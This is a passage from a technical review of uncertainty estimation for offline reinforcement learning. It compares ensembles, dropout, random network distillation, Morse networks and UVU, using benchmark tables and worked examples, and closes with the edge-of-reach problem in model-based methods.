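| U-shaped | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The advantage of 64 networks is clearest in the large mazes. With four networks, the score of 46.8 has a standard deviation of 14.7 across runs, so the lead over IQL's 39.6 could be due to chance. With 64, the lead is 33 points and the standard deviation is 7.0. The researchers chose the settings separately for each task, from eight combinations of k and the weight of the added term.

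The 2021 version has lower scores for most of these tasks, including 64.8 for the large maze with play data, and compares MSG only with CQL. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's antmaze scores and used the published ones instead.

Shared-LCB and Shared-Min failed to solve the medium and large mazes with either 4 or 64 networks. In the 2021 experiments, both scored 0.0 in both versions of the large maze. This is strong evidence that the choice of targets matters, because almost everything else in the code was the same. But it does not show that bonuses caused the failure, since excessive penalties could also wipe out the value of the goal over the hundreds of steps the ant needs to reach a single reward. Finding out which happened would require comparing the shared lower bounds with estimates made without pessimism.

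The walking-robot tasks were far less informative. MSG did about as well as CQL, and increasing the number of networks from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in these datasets, which makes learning from them similar to imitation. Even shared targets sometimes did well. In the 2021 experiments, Shared-LCB scored within three points of MSG, or slightly above it, on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but only about 30 on Hopper, where MSG scored over 80.

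The evidence on Shared-Min is less clear. According to the main text of the 2022 version, it performed about as well as MSG on the walking robots when both used four networks, but the appendix describes it as much worse than MSG and no better than a single network. With 64 networks, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's remained stable.

Outside D4RL, MSG also matched or beat the best existing methods on eight of nine control tasks from RL Unplugged, using networks about a sixtieth the size of theirs. The exception was the task of making a humanoid run, which seems to need a larger network.

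### Ensembles that share weights

Training 64 networks is expensive, so researchers in supervised learning have developed ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds within MSG:

- **Multi-Head:** one network with a separate final layer for each member.
- **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output): one network that receives N copies of the input side by side and returns N predictions.
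- **Batch Ensembles:** one set of weight matrices, which each member rescales with its own small vectors.

The table gives their scores on the two large-maze datasets, from the 2021 version, and their training speeds with 64 members, from the 2022 version.

| Method | Scores in the large maze | Training speed relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 64.8 and 68.8 | 0.11 |
| Multi-Head | 33.5 and 27.5 | 0.88 |
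| MIMO (better of two versions) | 26.0 and 20.5 | 0.61 |
| Batch Ensembles | 0 and 0 | 0.29 |
| Single network | 30.5 and 11.0 | 1 |

None of the more efficient ensembles reached 52% of the score of separate networks. On one dataset, Multi-Head scored only slightly higher than a single network, whose results were noisy.

Ghasemipour and colleagues interpreted such results differently in the two versions of their paper. In 2021, they wrote that some efficient variants outperformed the state of the art, which was then CQL, with scores of about 15. IQL raised the standard with scores of 39.6 and 47.5, and in the 2022 version they described all three kinds as "very unreliable" on antmaze because the variants failed with most settings.

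The ranking of the three more efficient methods also changed between versions. In 2021, Multi-Head did best on the walking robots, scoring 94.8 on Hopper's medium data against 41.6 for Batch Ensembles. In 2022, Ghasemipour and colleagues reported that Batch Ensembles now tended to do best there, as in supervised learning. They had changed several things by then, including increasing the number of training steps from one million to three million. The experiments therefore don't support any fixed ranking of these methods. Both versions did show a large gap between all three and separate networks on antmaze.

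That gap is the main evidence that success on supervised tasks may not carry over to offline RL. A plausible cause is that ensemble members that share layers generalise in similar ways, so they make similar errors where data are missing. The experiments measured only returns, so they can't confirm this.

A graphics processor can train many small networks in parallel, so training 64 separate networks took only about nine times as long as training one, and training four took less than half as long as CQL. The extra computation would be a much bigger problem for large networks, such as those that process language or images.

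### Diversity and the number of networks

Shared targets can also work very well. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that trains two Q-networks towards the lower of their estimates. Its first method, SAC-N, increases the number of networks from two to N and has no other protection against unfamiliar actions. SAC-N's targets are the same as Shared-Min's, apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour. The second method, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), adds a term that makes the networks more diverse.

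| Data | SAC (2 networks) | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Average of 18 walking-robot datasets | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, 25 human demonstrations | 4.3 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |

The CQL scores come from An and colleagues' own runs. The original CQL paper reports 86.6 for the Hopper data and 55.8 for the pen task.

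These results contradict a remark in the 2021 version of the MSG paper that no earlier offline method had relied solely on shared pessimistic targets. They also limit what the theorem implies, since a method that can produce bonuses may still perform very well on some tasks. But An and colleagues' main comparisons cover the walking robots and the robotic hand, not the ant mazes where shared targets failed.

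SAC-N needed as many as 500 networks on Hopper's medium data, whereas MSG gained nothing on the walking robots from having more than four. Part of the explanation is that N plays different roles in the two methods. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of N is on average

mean − c(N) × standard deviation,

where c(N) is about 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks to SAC-N therefore increases its pessimism. In MSG, k controls the pessimism separately, and a larger N only makes the measured spread more precise. A better score for a larger SAC-N ensemble is thus weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates have improved. Upadhyay makes a related point, that extra networks in SAC-N increase pessimism "uniformly". The penalty grows by the same factor everywhere, so the order in which it ranks actions stays the same on average.

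The studies' results still differ on the effect of adding networks. When Ghasemipour and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 64, Shared-Min got worse on more than half of the walking-robot datasets. An and colleagues, however, got better results on two such datasets by adding networks.

An and colleagues also tested whether the spread of estimates grows for unfamiliar actions. They trained ten networks on HalfCheetah's medium data and compared recorded actions with random ones in the same states. The random actions had a higher standard deviation and a larger penalty, which is the difference between the mean and the lowest estimate. Networks trained on shared targets can therefore still detect unfamiliar actions locally, which fits the toy problem, where the networks disagreed only inside the gap.

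They traced SAC-N's need for so many networks to the slopes of the Q-functions. All the networks train towards the same target at a recorded action, so they nearly agree there. Close to that action, their disagreement depends on how differently their estimates rise and fall:

variance at distance d ≈ d² × variance of the slopes in that direction.

In an invented example with a one-dimensional action, two networks estimate the value of the recorded action, 0, as 5. If their slopes are 1 and 1.2, their estimates for action 0.5 are 5.5 and 5.6. The lower estimate is above 5, so the policy moves away from the data with almost no penalty. If the slopes are 1 and −1, the estimates are 5.5 and 4.5. The lower estimate is then below 5 on either side of the recorded action, so the policy stays at that action.

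EDAC's extra term penalises pairs of networks whose gradients point in similar directions at recorded actions. With this term, EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper datasets, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500. It also trained faster than CQL on Hopper's medium dataset, taking 31 seconds per thousand steps compared with CQL's 38. But the term itself creates some of the disagreement between networks, so the amount of disagreement depends on the term's weight as well as on the data.

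On the medium datasets, both methods chose actions over a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL did, so they were not simply staying close to the recorded behaviour. Pessimism based on uncertainty is meant to allow this, but the result doesn't show that the networks' uncertainty estimates were low for the right unfamiliar actions.

### What later work has changed

Chenreddy and Delage kept the shared target but changed how the learner combines the estimates. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate separately for each action, which can produce a worst case that no network predicts. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One network values them at 10 and 0, and another at 0 and 10. Both networks predict an average of 5, but taking the minimum for each action gives 0. One alternative that Chenreddy and Delage tested computes the policy's average value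 under each network and then takes the lowest average, which here is 5. Another fits an ellipsoid around 90% of the networks' estimates, which accounts for how the values of different actions vary together and leaves out extreme networks.

In LunarLander with 1,000 transitions, SAC-N had an average normalised return of 69, the single-network version 74 and the ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 transitions, the returns were 98, 100 and 104. When data are scarce, the way a learner uses the estimates can therefore greatly affect its return, even if the networks are no better at estimating their uncertainty.

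Chenreddy and Delage also warn that shared targets can reduce the spread of the estimates to zero. Unless something else keeps the estimates apart, the training problem is best solved when they all equal the target. They recommend countermeasures such as stopping training early or adding a term that preserves some variety.

Researchers still use both shared and independent targets. *GEM* (2026) trains all its Q-networks towards one target and uses their minimum. *Real-Time Diffusion Policies for Games* (2025) gives each network its own target to keep the ensemble diverse, then trains the policy on either the mean or a lower confidence bound.

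Other methods create diversity more directly, but diverse networks do not necessarily give good uncertainty estimates. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds a training term that pushes each network away from its own Bellman target on data from altered environments. This should make the networks disagree on that data, if their errors differ. The method requires examples of unfamiliar conditions in advance, which an offline learner may not have.

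*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) measures how differently Q-networks rank 64 candidate actions in each of 1,000 states, including states from antmaze. Training the networks with different expectiles, which makes some more optimistic than others, can increase these differences. But such networks may rank actions differently even where data are plentiful, so the differences don't necessarily indicate a lack of data.

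Several results also suggest that a high return does not require a large ensemble. Upadhyay notes that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two Q-networks, can match or exceed EDAC. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a separate diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions, and its method did about as well with two Q-networks as with four on two HalfCheetah datasets.

Even an ensemble of two networks can improve performance, though. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ReBRAC and another recent method performed worse with only one Q-network on a large ant maze and an object-manipulation task. The paper's own method uses a single Q-network by design. ReBRAC's second network is there mainly to counteract overestimation, so its benefit is weak evidence of how well two networks measure uncertainty.

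The computation that large ensembles require is still a reason to look for substitutes. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the MIMO design as one such substitute, five years after its first version, in MSG, performed far worse than separate networks.

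## Estimators that avoid a full ensemble

Alternatives to a large ensemble estimate uncertainty with a single trained network, sometimes together with a second network whose random weights stay fixed. Most measure only local uncertainty, so their success in offline RL depends partly on whether the learning algorithm propagates that uncertainty back to earlier states.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Researchers commonly use it to prevent overfitting and normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and takes the variance of the Q-value over many passes as the uncertainty estimate. Wu and colleagues used this estimator with 100 passes in their LunarLander and Walker2d tests. They divided each transition's training loss by the variance of its target, rather than subtracting a penalty, so that uncertain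 targets had less influence.

The variance should be small for familiar pairs because training pushes every pass close to the target, whichever units are missing. Training does nothing to reduce it for other pairs. But the variance also depends on factors that have little to do with the data. Suppose a network's final layer adds up its units' contributions, and dropout sets each contribution to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps the average the same. Two units that contribute 5 each then give a Q-value of 10 with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Ten units that contribute 1 each give the same Q-value with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Doubling every contribution doubles both the Q-value and the standard deviation, so an action can look uncertain just because its value is high.

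In *DARL*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) concluded that neither dropout nor ensembles gave trustworthy uncertainty estimates in offline RL. In their toy problem, an agent moves along a line in steps of up to 1.2 and gets a reward of 1 for moving right and −1 otherwise. The 20,000 recorded steps cluster around −1 and 1, with almost nothing in between. Dropout gave most state-action pairs a similar uncertainty. The ensemble detected unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dropout may have failed because the Q-values the network was learning kept changing during training.

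The case against the ensemble is weaker. Zhang and colleagues judged the estimators by whether uncertainty grew with distance from the data, but didn't check whether predictions far from the data were wrong. If the ensemble's networks predicted the next state, as in the model-based method the paper cites, their agreement between the clusters may have been justified, because the next position is the current position plus the step, which is easy to learn. The reward is harder to predict because it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the data give little indication of where the jump is. An estimate of value uncertainty should therefore be high around zero.

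They also added random noise of four sizes to the recorded actions in two Hopper datasets, then divided each estimator's median uncertainty by its median at the smallest noise level. Dropout's curve stayed almost flat even at the largest noise level, and the ensemble missed small changes. Dropout may still rank actions better than its flat curve suggests, because the AUROC can be high even when the median rises only slightly. For example, if the uncertainty is spread evenly between 1.00 and 1.10 for familiar actions and between 1.08 and 1.20 for noisy ones, the median rises by only 9% but the AUROC is 98%. This could explain how Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 84.5% for random actions despite the flat curve.

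The returns of Wu and colleagues' method are also in dispute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list it as the worst of seven methods, with an average of 50.3 against 66.7 for CQL. The three papers report very different scores for it:

| Dataset | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
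| Hopper, medium | 88.9 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 127.4 | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 134.7 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 99.7 | 85.7 | 96.5 |

Different dataset versions may explain part of the gap, but the original scores are weak evidence for dropout until someone reproduces them. Replacing dropout with an ensemble made little difference in Wu and colleagues' experiments on the robotic hand.

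### Distance from the data

Zhang and colleagues proposed an estimator that measures distance directly. It first passes every recorded state-action pair through a fixed random network, which turns it into a list of fewer than ten numbers, called features. For a new pair, it finds the distance R in feature space to the k-th nearest recorded pair and computes

U = log(Rˡ),

where l is the number of features. This is a density estimate in disguise. If k of the m recorded pairs lie within a ball of radius R, the density there is about k divided by m times the ball's volume. The volume is proportional to Rˡ, so apart from a constant, U is the negative logarithm of the density.

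The short feature lists make the search fast enough to run during training, and training was only about 9% slower than with CQL. The random network must also roughly preserve distances, or the neighbours would be meaningless. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction can change by at most α times as much as the input does. Two inputs a distance of 1 apart are therefore between 1 − α and 1 + α apart after passing through a layer. This guarantee requires the layer's input and output to have the same size. A Hopper state-action pair has 14 numbers, and no continuous function can map 14 dimensions to fewer than ten without giving some different pairs the same output.

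The estimator still did well at detecting novelty. In the toy problem, it gave low uncertainty near the two clusters and high uncertainty between them. On the Hopper datasets, its estimates rose clearly at a noise level of 0.1. It also did slightly better than the best competitor on one standard anomaly-detection dataset and slightly worse on another. None of these tests compared the estimates with errors in predictions or values.

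The returns don't settle the matter either, because a separate term in the method keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The method scored 96.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, above CQL's 86.3, but only 63.7 on the medium data, where SAC-N had reached 100.3. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with SAC-N or EDAC.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks. The first, called the prior, has random weights that never change, and it turns a state-action pair into a list of numbers. The second, called the predictor, trains on the dataset to reproduce the prior's output. The uncertainty estimate is the squared difference between them:

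b(s, a) = ‖predictor(s, a) − prior(s, a)‖²

The prior's output has no meaning, but the predictor can learn it only from recorded pairs, so the predictor's error should be larger on other pairs. The method comes from online RL, where b is a bonus that encourages exploration.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting such bonuses in offline RL. They point out that it would achieve little to subtract b from the recorded reward, because the recorded pair is familiar and its b is close to zero. The penalty has to apply to the next action:

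target = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

At the maze junction, suppose b is 10 for the unrecorded right turn and 0 for the recorded step along the corridor. Subtracting the corridor step's b leaves the target for going forward at 11.88, while subtracting the right turn's b lowers it to 0.99 × (12 − 10) = 1.98. Bootstrapping then carries the penalty to earlier steps, even though b measures only local uncertainty.

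They tested b itself by comparing its values for recorded actions from Walker2d's medium data with its values for random actions, recorded actions with added noise, and recorded actions shuffled between states. The values hardly differed. They concluded that distillation was "not discriminative enough" and suggested that it might suit only the images and discrete actions for which it was invented. They switched to an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state-action pair and then tries to reconstruct the action. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for the altered actions. But an autoencoder failed in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, where it gave low uncertainty to actions between the two clusters.

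Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the distillation test on the same dataset and got a very different result. With a predictor and a prior of the same size, b separated recorded from altered actions about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 Q-networks. They found a possible cause in the earlier study's published code, where the predictor had two layers fewer than the prior. A predictor that is too small can't copy the prior even on the recorded data, so its error is high everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm this, because Rezaeifar and colleagues had not published the settings for their final experiments. A predictor that is too large can also be a problem, because it may copy the prior on unfamiliar pairs as well.

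### Detecting an unfamiliar action and avoiding it

Although b worked as a detector, when Nikulin and colleagues used it as a penalty in soft actor-critic, the policy still did worse than CQL. They suspected that the policy could not find the actions with a low penalty. A policy network improves in small steps, so the penalty has to decrease gradually as actions get closer to the recorded ones.

Suppose the recorded action is 0, and the penalty b is 0, 5, 3 and 6 for actions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every unrecorded action has a higher penalty than the recorded one, so the AUROC is 1. But a policy that starts at action 2 stays there, because the penalty rises in both directions.

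To test their suspicion, they removed the Q-networks and trained a policy mainly to minimise b. Such a policy should end up copying the recorded actions. With the usual design, in which the prior receives the state and action joined into one list, b remained much higher than on the recorded data. Sometimes the policy even moved further from the recorded actions. The policy succeeded when the state instead rescaled and shifted features that the prior had computed from the action:

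scale(s) × features(a) + shift(s)

This design is called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, it produced a penalty that sloped smoothly towards the recorded actions from everywhere. With the joined list, the slopes were noisy and pointed the right way only near the recorded actions. A design that needs more computation than FiLM also worked in a later test.

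The full method, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on the 18 walking-robot datasets, the same as EDAC. On the ant mazes it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for MSG with 64 networks and 63.0 for IQL. Nikulin and colleagues could not get SAC-N or EDAC to score above zero on the mazes, which supports the earlier finding that shared targets fail in them. A million training steps took about 20 minutes with SAC-RND, roughly the same as with an ensemble of ten networks, and seven hours with an ensemble of 500.

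The earlier failure was therefore evidence against one implementation of distillation, not against the idea itself. The result depended on the size of the predictor and on how the state and action entered the prior, neither of which is part of the idea. Before rejecting an estimator, researchers can use the dataset alone to check whether its uncertainty is low on recorded data and whether a policy can learn to minimise it.

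Success can also depend on the implementation. Nikulin and colleagues chose the predictor's design by comparing returns on six datasets, and the average returns of four designs ranged from 67.3 to 99.9. They also set the penalty's weight separately for each dataset, from 0.1 to 25 on the walking robots. They estimate that a user would have to try at least five policies in the environment to get satisfactory results. They did not test images or discrete actions, so the best design for those may differ.

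### Morse networks

A distillation predictor learns only from recorded pairs, and its error elsewhere depends on how it happens to generalise. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, use a Morse network, which also trains on random actions. The network f takes a state and an action and tries to output the action again. Its score is

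M(s, a) = exp(−(λ²/2) ‖f(s, a) − a‖²),

where λ sets how quickly the score falls as the output moves away from the action. The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a poor one, and 1 − M is the uncertainty estimate. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

average of −log M over recorded pairs + average of M over recorded states with random actions

Minimizing the first average raises the scores of recorded actions, and minimizing the second lowers the scores of random ones. If p is the density of recorded actions at a given state and action, and u is the density of random ones, the training loss there is −p log M + uM. A sufficiently flexible network minimizes this loss at M = p/u, or at M = 1 if p is larger than u. An action that is a tenth as common in the data as among the random actions therefore gets a score of 0.1.

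Both averages use the same states, so this result does not depend on how often the dataset visits a state. The score therefore measures how common an action is in a state, and it can be high even if the dataset contains very little experience of that state. Training does not determine the score for states outside the data.

Zhou and colleagues added the estimator to CQL and used it in two ways. They relaxed CQL's pessimism for familiar actions, and they excluded actions with low scores before querying an oracle about which of two actions was better. Typical scores varied between datasets, so they set the cut-off a certain number of standard deviations below each dataset's mean. The method averaged 91.4 on nine walking-robot datasets, where CQL averaged 79.1, and 75.8 on the ant mazes, where CQL averaged 49.0.

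These returns are weak evidence about the estimator, because the oracle answered 90,000 questions. The oracle was the Q-function of a stronger policy trained partly through online interaction, so the method had information that the dataset did not contain. Removing one component at a time suggested that the relaxed pessimism helped more on the walking robots and the filter helped more in the mazes. This is some evidence that the scores are useful, but it does not show that they are low where the Q-values are wrong.

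### Universal value-function uncertainties

Distances, distillation errors and Morse scores all describe a single state-action pair. Zanger and colleagues designed universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) to measure value uncertainty directly. UVU also has a fixed random network, g, and a trained network, u, but u learns to recover g's outputs by bootstrapping, the way a Q-network learns values, instead of training to copy them directly.

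This requires a reward for which g is the correct Q-function. A Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, so g(s, a) has to equal the reward plus γg(s′, a′). The reward must therefore be

r_g = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′).

The network u trains on the recorded transitions with r_g in place of the real reward, and the policy under evaluation chooses the next action a′. Both u and g also take a description of that policy as input, so a single model can estimate uncertainty for many policies. The uncertainty estimate is (u − g)².

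To see where errors remain, let e = u − g. The training target for u(s, a) is

r_g + γu(s′, a′) = g(s, a) + γ[u(s′, a′) − g(s′, a′)].

If u fits this target exactly, then

e(s, a) = γe(s′, a′).

So the error at a recorded step is γ times the error at the next one. If the policy's path stays within the data until the episode ends, e is zero along the whole path because there is no error to pass back. If the path reaches an unrecorded action, no target constrains u there, so u generally differs from g. In the five-state chain with the missing step out of state 3, if e is 10 at that step and γ = 0.9, then e is 9 at state 2 and 8.1 at state 1, matching the ensemble's standard deviations.

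Randomness in the environment does not by itself create an error, because u = g satisfies the equation for every transition, whichever next state occurred. UVU can therefore exclude aleatoric uncertainty, as a good epistemic estimator should. However, it may also miss uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the data contain only one trip through the "black hole" in OGBench's maze, and cover everything the policy does from the exit reached on that trip, e can be zero even though the probability of each exit is almost unknown. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members train on identical transitions. Bootstrap resampling can reduce it.

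Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy, the average of e²/2 equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained Q-networks. They halve e² because u and g both start with random weights. They also prove that a UVU model with M separate outputs estimates this variance as precisely as an ensemble of M + 1 Q-networks, even if the outputs share all their hidden layers.

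That second result may seem surprising, since Multi-Head ensembles also share hidden layers and did badly on antmaze. The outputs behave independently in infinitely wide networks, but they may not in networks of practical size. The theory also leaves out feature learning, which Ghasemipour and colleagues suspected was important for their ensembles. Experiments therefore have to show whether the equivalence is useful in practice.

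### The task-rejection experiment

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in their grid world with four coloured doors. Each task specifies one of six colours, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it opens the matching door. It then continues from a random position until 50 steps have passed.

The training data came from a learning agent that acted normally when the correct door was in the south or west wall. When the door was in the north or east wall, a fixed random network chose the actions, so the dataset contained few useful examples of reaching it.

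At the start of each test episode, the agent saw the layout and had to reject four of the six tasks. It then received one of the remaining two. If every wall has one door and no colour repeats, only two tasks are both possible and well covered by the data, so a perfect estimator would keep those two. Each agent rejected the tasks with the highest uncertainty for its preferred first action, except a plain deep Q-network (DQN), which rejected tasks at random.

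The table gives the average returns for the smallest and largest grids. The ensembles also used random priors, as did some of the ensembles used by Koul and colleagues.

| Method | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Local distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Distillation with propagation | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
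| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The two versions of distillation provide the most informative comparison. At size 5, propagating the uncertainty along the policy's path raised the return from 3.94 to 10.41, almost as high as the largest ensemble's. The first action of a task is usually familiar, even when the data don't show how to finish the task. To reject the right tasks, the agent therefore needs an estimate of value uncertainty, which reflects whether its later actions will go outside the data.

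Local distillation did worse than random rejection at every grid size. Ignoring the future would explain a score close to random rejection's, but not a worse one, so the method's estimates must have favoured the wrong tasks. Perhaps the random network often got stuck near its starting position, which would have filled the dataset with early steps from failed attempts and made those tasks look familiar. Given the history of distillation, an implementation problem is also possible.

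UVU matched the ensemble of 35 within the margin of error at both sizes, with much less computation. Its advantage over distillation with propagation was small at size 5 but more than a point at size 10. Since the returns also depend on how well each agent performs the tasks it keeps, small differences may not reflect better uncertainty estimates.

Zanger and colleagues designed the dataset so that local novelty would be a poor guide, so the result doesn't mean that local estimators are useless. SAC-RND uses one successfully because its training targets carry the penalty back to earlier steps. The experiment was also easier for the estimators than pessimistic learning would be. The agents used uncertainty only to reject tasks, so their policies could not learn to exploit actions that an estimator wrongly treated as safe.

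## What the final return does and does not show

Most papers judge an uncertainty estimator by the return of a policy trained with it. The reasoning is that a better estimator assigns more uncertainty to wrong predictions, so the learner avoids the actions those predictions favour and its policy earns a higher return. Inferring a better estimator from a higher return is valid only if every one of these steps holds and nothing else raised the return.

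### Accurate warnings and how a learner uses them

Acting on correct uncertainty estimates can lower the return. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine 100 times. The first arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains only that arm. An ensemble was correctly about ten times more uncertain about the second arm. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always picks the first arm. If the second arm pays out more often, the agent would have earned more by ignoring the uncertainty.

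The cautious agent was compared with one trained, without a penalty, on the ensemble's full range of possible payouts. That agent learned to try the second arm for a while and keep whichever arm was better. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better. The uncertainty estimates were the same in every case, so the differences in return came from how each agent used them and from the unseen arm's actual payout.

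Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also gave the same estimates u(s, a) to different learners. One subtracts a multiple of u from its training targets. The other, deep-SPIBB, limits how far the new policy π can move from the policy β that collected the data:

sum over all actions of u(s, a) × |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε

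Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Suppose β turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and u is 0.5 for left and 2 for right. Moving ten percentage points from left to right uses 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 of the allowance ε. At ε = 0 the policy copies β, however bad the estimates are. The pessimistic learner has no such fallback, because with a very large penalty it chooses the actions with the lowest estimated uncertainty, including those whose uncertainty is underestimated.

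Deep-SPIBB had a higher return than the pessimistic learner on nine of ten kinds of dataset from two small games, and a version with separate limits for training and evaluation had a higher return on all ten. On Atari games, with 1% of the usual data, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as high as plain imitation, while the pessimistic learner never matched imitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that deep-SPIBB can benefit from good uncertainty estimates and is robust to bad ones. On Atari, deep-SPIBB only roughly equalled CQL, which uses no explicit uncertainty estimate, and they attribute this to poor estimates.

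A researcher who had tried these estimates only in the pessimistic learner would probably have rejected them. But that learner used a weak form of pessimism. It penalised the recorded action in each transition, whereas Rezaeifar and colleagues had recommended a year earlier that the penalty apply to the policy's next action. The experiment therefore shows that how a learner uses an estimate matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that constraints are better than penalties in general.

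### The edge-of-reach problem

An uncertainty penalty can also produce a high return by fixing a different problem from the one it was designed for. The clearest evidence is the experiment in which Sims and colleagues replaced a learned model of the environment with the true simulator.

The methods studied train on short simulated paths, or rollouts, often one to five steps long, because a learned model's errors accumulate. When the true simulator replaces the learned model, the methods' penalties for uncertainty about the next state fall to zero.

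The table shows normalised scores for MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
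| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell by 22% and 31% on two more. Sims and colleagues call this complete failure, which is too strong for HalfCheetah. The true-simulator results for HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data are identical, including their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error. Because all penalties of this kind vanish in the true simulator, the same results apply to other methods that share MOBILE's basic procedure.

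The cause is that the simulated paths stop too early. In a hypothetical corridor of numbered cells, the dataset covers cells 1 to 5 and simulated paths last two steps. A path that starts at cell 5 can reach cell 7, but only on its last step. Cell 7 is therefore an edge-of-reach state, meaning that it appears in the training data as a next state but no simulated step starts there.

Suppose all rewards are 0 and the network happens to assign a value of 100 to moving on from cell 7. The target for moving right from cell 6 is then 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the target from cell 5 is about 98. Nothing corrects the 100, because training never updates the value at cell 7 directly. More simulated paths of the same length wouldn't correct it, and neither would a perfect model, because the model is never used to predict what happens after cell 7.

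The error can also grow. When training raises the value at cell 6, a network that treats the two cells as similar raises the value at cell 7 too. If its estimate for cell 7 is always 2% above the one for cell 6, each round of training multiplies both by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. After 2,000 rounds they are roughly 300 million times as large. If the gap were 1%, the factor would be just under 1 and the values would slowly shrink.

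This is how the Q-values in the Walker2d experiment could rise beyond 10¹⁰ while sampled rewards stayed below 10. The learned model's average reward per step was 3.96, the same as in the real environment, so the high Q-values did not come from inflated rewards.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics throughout but cut the simulated paths to 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent improved at first, then began heading for edge-of-reach states and ended up ignoring the reward. When the researchers substituted correct values at those states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states the agent sampled, it succeeded. This is strong evidence because the substitution corrected only the suspected cause.

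With the true simulator, zero is the correct estimate of local uncertainty, so some of the worst returns in the table came with perfect local estimates. The learner lacked an estimate of value uncertainty. RAVL supplies one by training several Q-networks towards the lowest of their estimates. In the small environment, these networks disagreed most at edge-of-reach states. Penalties on the learned model probably helped because model uncertainty also tends to be higher far from the data. The correlation between one such penalty and the variance of RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are modest, so this may not be the full explanation.

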